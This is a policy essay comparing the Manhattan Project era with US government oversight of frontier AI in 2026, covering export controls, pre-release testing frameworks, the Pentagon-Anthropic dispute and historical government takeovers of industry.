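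The Germans forecast the timing of a bomb better than the Americans did. Speer understood that a bomb would take three or four years. The Americans, with far more money and no bombs falling on their factories, took almost three years from September 1942. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The May 1941 review that had disappointed Bush gave the right date, while the MAUD report and Bush gave dates that were too early. The United States committed to the project partly because it believed the wrong dates. An accurate date might have led American officials to the same conclusion as the Germans, although they might have gone ahead anyway out of fear of a German bomb.

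Popp and colleagues doubt that the German army ever made an informed decision. Its report of February 1942 praised plutonium in the introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters recorded no work on it and did not explain how a bomb would explode. Nobody in Germany had produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Popp and colleagues think that a well-organised plutonium project begun by about mid-1940 would have had a small chance of producing a few bombs in 1944. By 1942 it was too late by any estimate. In 1940, when there might still have been time, the army had no estimate and saw no reason to ask for one because it had just defeated France.

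Walker judges the scientists more kindly and thinks they did what they could with the materials they had. But he agrees that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required. Early attention gave Germany a head start of several months, which it did not use.

### Racing an opponent who had stopped

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues that the American race for the bomb rested on a mistake. Scientists such as Szilard, who had dreaded nuclear weapons for years, helped to build them because they believed Hitler might get them first. But none of Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. Belfield thinks the United States would not have made such an effort without the scientists' advocacy, and would have found the cost hard to justify in peacetime. On this view, their main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps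 by a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the chances of international control might have been better.

Belfield's second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and the United States hurried to build its own. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

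The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the scientists brought the bomb forward by a decade. Einstein's letter probably did little to speed up the American programme, and the MAUD report, which did more, was written in Britain when it was already at war with Germany. Nobody knows how long a peacetime government would have waited. But the point that the scientists acted on a mistaken belief does not depend on how much time they saved, and Einstein came to agree with it. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail, though he may have blamed himself for more than he had caused.

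Ord, who does not discuss Belfield, judges the scientists by what they could have known. Germans had discovered fission, their government had acted first, and their industry could support a huge weapons programme. Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with atomic bombs. He acknowledges that signs of American work slightly sped up the German project and so probably made a German bomb more likely. Although Belfield speaks of a mistake, he grants that the scientists were arguably right on the evidence they had, so he and Ord disagree less than it seems about whether to start. The remaining question is when the Allies should have noticed that they were racing alone.

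The Allies had some early evidence that Germany was not rushing to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by physicists a bomb project would have needed. Heisenberg also published a book on cosmic rays, from which Soviet scientists concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb. Peierls surveyed the German journals for the first few years of the war, saw no sign of a crash programme, and called his findings reassuring. By contrast, the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from American journals.

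A reader could not fully trust the German papers, because they might have been a trick. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer that a German paper seemed to show its authors were far behind, but that they might be feigning ignorance. The Americans probably never studied the German publications systematically, and Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on a programme they feared so much. According to Houghton, American intelligence believed Germany was well ahead until 1944, when it discovered that Germany would not have a bomb in time.

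Ignorance of Germany's progress also did harm, because it led the Americans to begin designing a weapon that they imagined Germany already had. In late 1942 they realised that reactors could produce radioactive poisons, and feared that Germany had been running a reactor for years and might contaminate Allied food supplies. By mid-1943 some of the leading physicists were working out which isotopes would make the best poison and how to spread it. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

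Better information could sometimes have intensified the rivalry, though. Ord thinks accurate news about Germany before 1942 would probably have sped the Americans up, and that if the Germans had known the size of the American effort in 1942, they would very likely have expanded their own.

By 1944 the fear of a German bomb was fading, but the work went on. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue, although everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources for a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that autumn that there was no German programme to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign over it. The war with Japan gave the others a reason to stay, and so much money and labour had gone into the project that stopping was hardly an option. A project that began with a mistaken belief about a rival can therefore continue after the belief is corrected,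 because by then people have other reasons to finish it.

### War with Iran, rivalry with China

Governments are becoming aware of AI during a period of armed conflict. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, and in July Fortune reported Iranian strikes on 85 American military sites in the Gulf. In November Trump and Xi were still discussing how to restore normal oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

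Unlike in 1942, the United States has not mobilised its whole economy. The Pentagon's budget is about 3 percent of GDP, whereas the Second World War took about half. A government could not hide spending on AI in the defence budget as Roosevelt hid spending on the bomb. In June, the five large technology companies expected to spend about three-quarters as much as the Pentagon this year. A president who wanted to pay for frontier AI with public money would have to ask Congress openly.

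When officials discuss AI, the rival they mention is China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, and the Department of Energy later used the same comparison. Belfield had warned against such a sprint, which he defined as a project that uses as large a share of GDP in its peak year as the Manhattan Project did. American companies have since spent a much larger share, without any government deciding to race. Belfield also advised scientists to make sure that a rival is racing before they call for a sprint, but his advice came too late to prevent this one.

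Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, because the beliefs that make it seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. A government would race only if it believed that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, the side that is behind has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power might also be too powerful for its makers to control, especially if they had skimped on safety to win.

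Someone who favours racing can reply that staying behind would also be dangerous if the other side did not stop. The argument against racing works best if each government prefers a mutual halt to winning and can check that the other has halted. If either condition fails, they may race even though both know it is a bad idea. The Allies and Germany could not have discussed a halt in 1942, but Washington and Beijing can discuss one now.

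The American belief that China is technically capable does not repeat the mistake about Germany, though other American beliefs about China might. In May 2026 David Sacks said that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. He was roughly right, because by November the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could break into Firefox. An American agency can download and test such a model, whereas Oppenheimer had to guess from a physics paper.

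China's intentions are harder to establish. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They repeated these positions in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's statements are weak evidence of what China intends. He may be sincere, but a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader, so he would have reason to call for safeguards even if he meant to race. China's much lower spending on data centres is better evidence, and it suggests that China is not yet matching the American effort.

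Trump and Xi did agree in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen they settled on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". The same article reports that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

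An agreement without details does not stop a race, but the talks could still correct a false belief about the other side. The Allies had no such opportunity with Germany, but they did with the Soviet Union, their ally. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, but Churchill refused.

### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and technology executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony. The order would have let companies voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Trump called off the signing hours before it was due to take place.

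When Trump backed off an AI executive order, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, people familiar with the discussions gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes last-minute calls to the president from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and that a later administration would make it compulsory.

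If the unnamed sources are right, Trump used the race with China to justify a decision he wanted to make anyway. The episode would then be poor evidence that fear of China drives American policy, but still good evidence of how officials can use that fear. The thought of a rival led Roosevelt to approve more government involvement in 1942, whereas Trump cited a rival in 2026 as a reason for less. They differed because companies, rather than the government, are building AI. Roosevelt had to act for the United States to compete at all, but Trump could believe that American companies would stay ahead if he left them alone.

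The argument about the lead is weaker than it sounds. If every company had held back every new model for the full 90 days and kept working in the meantime, each release would have come 90 days later than planned, but the delay would not have grown from one model to the next. If China was about six months behind, as Sacks's forecast implied, the wait would have cut the lead by at most half, and only in public products, since the developers could still have used the models themselves. The reduction would be larger if testing held up the training of the next model, or if Sacks was right that the scheme would grow into something stricter.

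More than 60 of Trump's political allies had signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79 percent wanted the government to test models first. Trump signed a version of the order twelve days after the postponement.

### Urgency to build and urgency to supervise

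Both sides of the argument in May said that time was short. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, told Axios that "we don't have time to waste" in setting up proper testing. Sacks wanted immediate steps to strengthen computer systems against the Chinese models he expected, but opposed the testing order. People who agreed that the matter was urgent could therefore support different policies. It matters whether they feel urgency to build, which means having a capability before a rival does, or urgency to supervise, which means having tests, rules and defences in place before the capability spreads.

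The fission case is a useful guide to the urgency to build. In less than a year, fear of a German bomb moved Washington from believing that a bomb was possible to committing to build one, and the fear lasted for two years after Germany had given up. Germany's decision to give up has no close parallel in AI, however. The German army could abandon the bomb because the war would end, and a weapon that arrived afterwards would be useless. The rivalry between the United States and China has no expected end date. An official who hears that some AI capability is four years away cannot conclude that it will come too late to matter, so doubts about timing would not stop an American or Chinese project as they stopped the German one.

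The years 1939 to 1942 provide much less evidence about urgency to supervise, because there was no working bomb yet. The closest case is a safety check that the builders carried out on their own work. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to tell Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. Further calculations convinced the group that the reaction was impossible.

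The wartime group was right, but Ord is not satisfied with how it reached the answer. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a separate team should have repeated the analysis, or that someone should have been assigned to argue against going ahead. He worries because of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of five megatons and got three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. They had spent longer on that calculation than the wartime group had spent on Teller's.

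The closest modern equivalent is a company testing its own model before release while a competitor is close behind. The wartime check supports having someone outside the company test the model too. It does not help predict what would make a government want outside testing, because no government was demanding the check in 1942.

A supervising government also faces a different kind of deadline from Bush's. His was the end of the war, and he could try to meet it by spending more on the bomb. The deadline for supervision is the day a model can first do something dangerous. The companies determine when that happens, and officials can only estimate it. A government that prepares a year too early pays testers for a year when they have little to do, but if it prepares a year too late, they have to start with models that banks, hospitals and criminals may already be using.

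## What a government can do once it has noticed

An official who believes in the danger and prepares for it early still needs some power over the companies. In 1942 the American government gained power over fission by paying for the work. AI companies do not depend on public money, so in 2026 officials had to look for other means, and they found more than one would expect from their stated opposition to regulation.

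### Control that came with the money

Once Roosevelt's government had committed to the bomb, the Army awarded the contracts, owned the plants and paid nearly everyone who worked in them. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and left the patents to the government. The armed forces were the only customer. Army security officers decided who could know what, and General Groves could keep a scientist out of a laboratory by refusing him a clearance. There were no private bomb-makers, so Groves didn't need a law giving him power over them.

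The fission model's sixth claim is that once a state commits to the technology, it takes it over. In 1942 commitment and takeover were nearly the same act, because a government that agreed to pay for uranium plants had agreed to own them.

In AI, investors and customers supply the money, companies employ the researchers, the Pentagon is a minor customer, and developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Becoming convinced that AI is decisive doesn't give a president any of these roles. He can buy from the companies, make requests of them, threaten them, or use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and Trump's administration did all four in 2026.

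### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing to a federal policy on frontier models. Trump signed it twelve days after postponing an earlier version. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

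The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to those partners, not to the public. Press coverage was often unclear about this. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), for example, describes a 30-day review "before release". The order sets no length for the stage in which only partners have the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The rejected May draft had allowed 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

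Companies have no duty to take part. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, finds no penalty for staying out, but warns that a company that declines may be at a disadvantage when officials award contracts or choose trusted partners. The order also provided no new money. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

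Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, access to major models for testing before and after release. The main change was to put an intelligence agency in charge of the assessment. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they can on ordinary federal standards.

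The secrecy makes sense because a detailed test of hacking ability can double as instructions for hacking. The NSA also has people who can judge the results. But it breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it has its own uses for the abilities it is assessing, and a foreign developer might well refuse to give it a model. The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

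### Fifty-six days

Trump signed the order 56 days after Bessent and Powell summoned the bank chiefs on 7 April. Roosevelt's government took about eleven months from believing a bomb could be built to committing to build one, so one could conclude that Washington moved six times as fast on AI.

The start and end points of that comparison are both poorly matched. Officials had heard about Mythos before 7 April, and about AI in general many years earlier, so the meeting marks neither when they began paying attention nor when the capability first existed. The decisions of September 1942 gave a programme of factory-building a general and a top priority rating, whereas in the order of June 2026 Trump asked agencies to design some tests. A closer match for the order is the Uranium Committee, which first met ten days after Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt. Trump took more than five times as long.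 Committees and voluntary frameworks take little effort to create, so neither president's speed in creating one is much evidence of how strongly he believed.

If AI capability doubles every four months, the best models improved by a factor of about 1.4 in the 56 days between the meeting and the order. The framework was due on 1 August, 116 days after the meeting, which is enough time for them to improve by a factor of 1.9. In the meantime, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so the agencies were writing rules for a newer generation of models than the one that had alarmed them.

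### A recall and a request

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that required nothing of developers, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban applied wherever the user lived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disputed the directive but disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign.

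The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's account of it. On 26 June, officials let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

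The ban lasted 18 days, but it showed that the government had a power few people had expected. Anthropic can switch off its models for everyone within hours because they run on computers it controls. The same directive would have had little effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

Next, in late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company sent officials the names of customers, and the officials responded with their views. OpenAI said this kind of process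 should not become the "long-term default".

Officials restricted a model that OpenAI's own tests had placed below critical, the company's highest category of danger. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but produced no working attack. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after a thirteen-day wait and what it called a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth".

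### Is it a licence?

Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results on his first day in office. Less than eighteen months later, his officials were approving customer lists. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Roytburg and Nolan's article that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, goes further and describes the ban on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every other developer.

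The evidence for a threat is mostly timing. OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after its main competitor's models had gone offline, and it probably took that into account. But it also had its own reasons to cooperate. It was helping to design the framework, and it said a short delay was the best route to a wide release. No company has yet refused such a request, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

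Just Security argues that the administration could not have created formal licensing without an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Courts also expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. An informal request is harder to challenge, because a company that has agreed to a delay has little basis to sue. Waiting thirteen days also does less harm to a company about to sell shares to the public than a lawsuit against its regulator would. The lack of a licensing law may therefore have left officials with more freedom than a law would have given them, since a law would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal.

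*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August it had finished its AI framework by the deadline but would not reveal its contents. Officials went over it the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covers the smaller developers, who were left to guess what the framework said.

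People briefed on those meetings described some of the contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Developers are to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

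Two of these choices limit what the government can learn. The framework excludes open models, although by November one of those, GLM 5.3, could break into an up-to-date browser. And a model that is nearly ready for release is one that its developer may already have used internally for months. An official who sees it then knows more than the public but is still behind the company. (The NSA may see models earlier through other arrangements, if VandeHei's reporting is right.)

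CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, a week after Hale (2026) described a lawsuit over it in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces are not independent judgements. Nobody had reported a release by early December.

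The White House obtained another voluntary promise in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it centres on independent audits and internal controls, and describes it as "morally binding", which presumably means that no court would enforce it.

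### Many offices, different knowledge

The events of 2026 involved many offices with different powers and different ideas of the problem, so saying that "the government" recognised AI that spring is a convenient simplification.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The president | Ordered agencies to design voluntary tests | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models | No |
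| Late June | Two White House offices | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | In law, yes |
| Early August | Treasury, NSA, CISA and others | Completed the secret framework | Yes |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court | Upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic | No, except by appeal |
| Late September | The White House and six companies | Agreed on audits and internal controls | Yes |

Some of these offices worked against each other. The Commerce Department's AI testing unit, CAISI, had become the government's main evaluator of frontier models. In June, as the agencies began designing the new tests, the White House curbed it, Gizmodo reported. That month, the president also directed the national security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, while the Pentagon was in court to keep one leading developer out of its supply chain. Sacks,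 by then Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied him against the testing order, while Bessent and Wiles had gone to meet Amodei.

Congress knew less than any of them, and most members could not read the review framework they had to legislate about. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that several senators wrote to the administration to ask what the framework contained, and that in August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Members introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, but passed none of them.

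Knowledge was just as uneven in 1941, when Lyman Briggs kept the MAUD report from his own committee. Anyone who asked that August what the American government believed about uranium would have heard different answers in Briggs's office and in Bush's. When Bush brought Roosevelt the British findings in October, the president restricted discussion of policy to himself and five others: Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff.

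Roosevelt could decide how the whole country responded to fission because he controlled the money and could keep Congress out. Trump cannot do the same with AI, because judges rule on his officials' decisions and states pass their own laws. California sued OpenAI in November, while the federal government was relying on promises.

When a government notices matters less than which office notices and what that office is allowed to do. CAISI had years of experience with frontier models but no power to stop one. The Commerce Department could remove two such models from the market in a day because Congress had given it authority over exports, long before anyone thought of using that authority this way.

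Britain and the European Union divide knowledge and power differently again. Levi and colleagues describe Britain's testing as voluntary but better established than American testing, and AISI publishes results. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with large penalties. But most frontier developers are American, so British testers depend on the companies' cooperation. European officials can fine a company or bar its product from their market, but they cannot easily regulate a model that the company uses only in California.

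### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The longest dispute of the year was over what the government can demand as a customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might compromise military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day, according to the Center for American Progress.

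Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

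Unlike an army that owned its laboratory, the Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic over terms of use, and the government's leverage turned out to be limited. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and damage its reputation, but the company had plenty of other customers and did not give way. Other parts of the government also wanted its help. Within weeks of the dispute, Treasury officials were relying on what Anthropic told them about Mythos. When the Commerce Department first relaxed its June ban, the users it readmitted were government organisations.

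Anthropic's refusal did not achieve much either. The company could withhold its own models from uses it objected to, but a competitor was immediately available to supply AI for them. Joseph Rotblat's resignation from Los Alamos in 1944 had the same weakness. A refusal changes what a government can do only if no other supplier is able and willing to provide the same thing.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the contract. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Every developer that updates its own models has that ability. If the argument were taken further than the court took it, the military would be reluctant to depend on any model that a private company controls and would have a reason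 to want its own.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction that the state would end up in control of AI came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected Washington to become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and to start some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thought the government might bind the companies by contract, as the Pentagon does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or merge their efforts into a joint venture, rather than seize them.

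He was right that the government would become alarmed. In June 2024, few people expected that within two years a vice president would be calling AI executives about attacks on water plants. Other events since then also point in the direction he predicted. The NSA has asked developers to pause some of their cryptography research and is considering security clearances for it, and officials have decided who may use a new model.

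The project does not exist yet, though the years he gave for it are only now approaching. No American agency directs the training of a frontier model. The companies still own the data centres, employ the researchers and choose what to build. When officials intervened, they took a narrow power and gave it back after 18 days in Anthropic's case and 13 in OpenAI's. These actions suggest that the government so far wants a say over dangerous releases and little else.

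Aschenbrenner predicts both that the state will be alarmed by AI and that it will take over AI development. The fission case makes these predictions hard to separate. But a government alarmed by AI in 2026 could use the technology without owning it, and could try supervising its development before taking over.

### How often Washington takes over

American governments have taken control of private industries before.

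| Industry | What the government took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, December 1917 | Operation of the lines, in wartime | The owners got them back in March 1920 |
| Telephone and telegraph, August 1918 | Operation, in wartime | The owners got them back a year later |
| Steel mills, April 1952 | Possession, during the Korean War | The Supreme Court ruled against the president in June 1952 |
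| Airport security screening, November 2001 | Most of the work, after the attacks of 11 September | Still federal |
| General Motors, 2009 | About 61 percent of the shares, in bankruptcy | The Treasury sold the last of them in 2013 |

The government intervened in all of these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how likely it is to intervene. A fairer sample would include major technologies whether or not the government took them over. Private firms built most of America's railways, telephone lines and electrical grid. The federal government took over the operation of the railways and telephone lines during the First World War and returned both within little more than two years. It never took over the grid as a whole, although it built large dams and power systems. Computing, software and the commercial internet have remained private. Judging by this record, a permanent takeover in peacetime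 would be very unusual, but a temporary one during a major war would not.

Atomic energy is the exception, because Congress made it a state monopoly in 1946 and private companies could not own reactors until the law changed in 1954. But the government had built that industry itself, so Congress was only keeping what the government already owned.

The best argument for expecting a takeover despite the base rate is that none of the private industries in the table could have given its owner power over other countries. If officials came to believe that one company's next model could disable a rival's defences, the history of the telephone would be a poor guide to what they would do. They might also conclude that no private company could protect such a model from foreign spies, which was one of Aschenbrenner's main arguments.

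A government that took over AI development would face obstacles that Groves did not. It would have to replace the money companies now spend, or persuade investors to keep supplying it. The Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure decision limits what a president can seize without Congress. Researchers could resign, and many are not American citizens. Most of the physicists in 1942 joined willingly because they feared Hitler, and a peacetime seizure would have no such appeal. If China were only about six months behind, a year of confusion in the American laboratories could erase the lead that the takeover was supposed to protect.

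A government also has less reason to own a technology if it can get what it wants by less drastic means. So far Washington has obtained early access, delays and a temporary withdrawal without buying shares in any frontier developer. These measures work well against a dangerous product, because officials can act before customers get it, but they do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research, because the company can use it without asking permission. If the most worrying models are internal ones, officials will want power over training and internal use. Amodei's proposed law would give them some of that power while leaving the companies in private hands, so even much stronger control would not require a takeover.

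A major war or a financial collapse would be most likely to change this. The federal government took control of the railways and telephones during the war in 1917 and 1918, and of General Motors when it went bankrupt in 2009. If investors stopped paying for data centres before the companies could support themselves, and officials thought the work too important to lose to China, the government would have to pay for it. It would then control the funding, as the Army did in 1942, and could set the terms.
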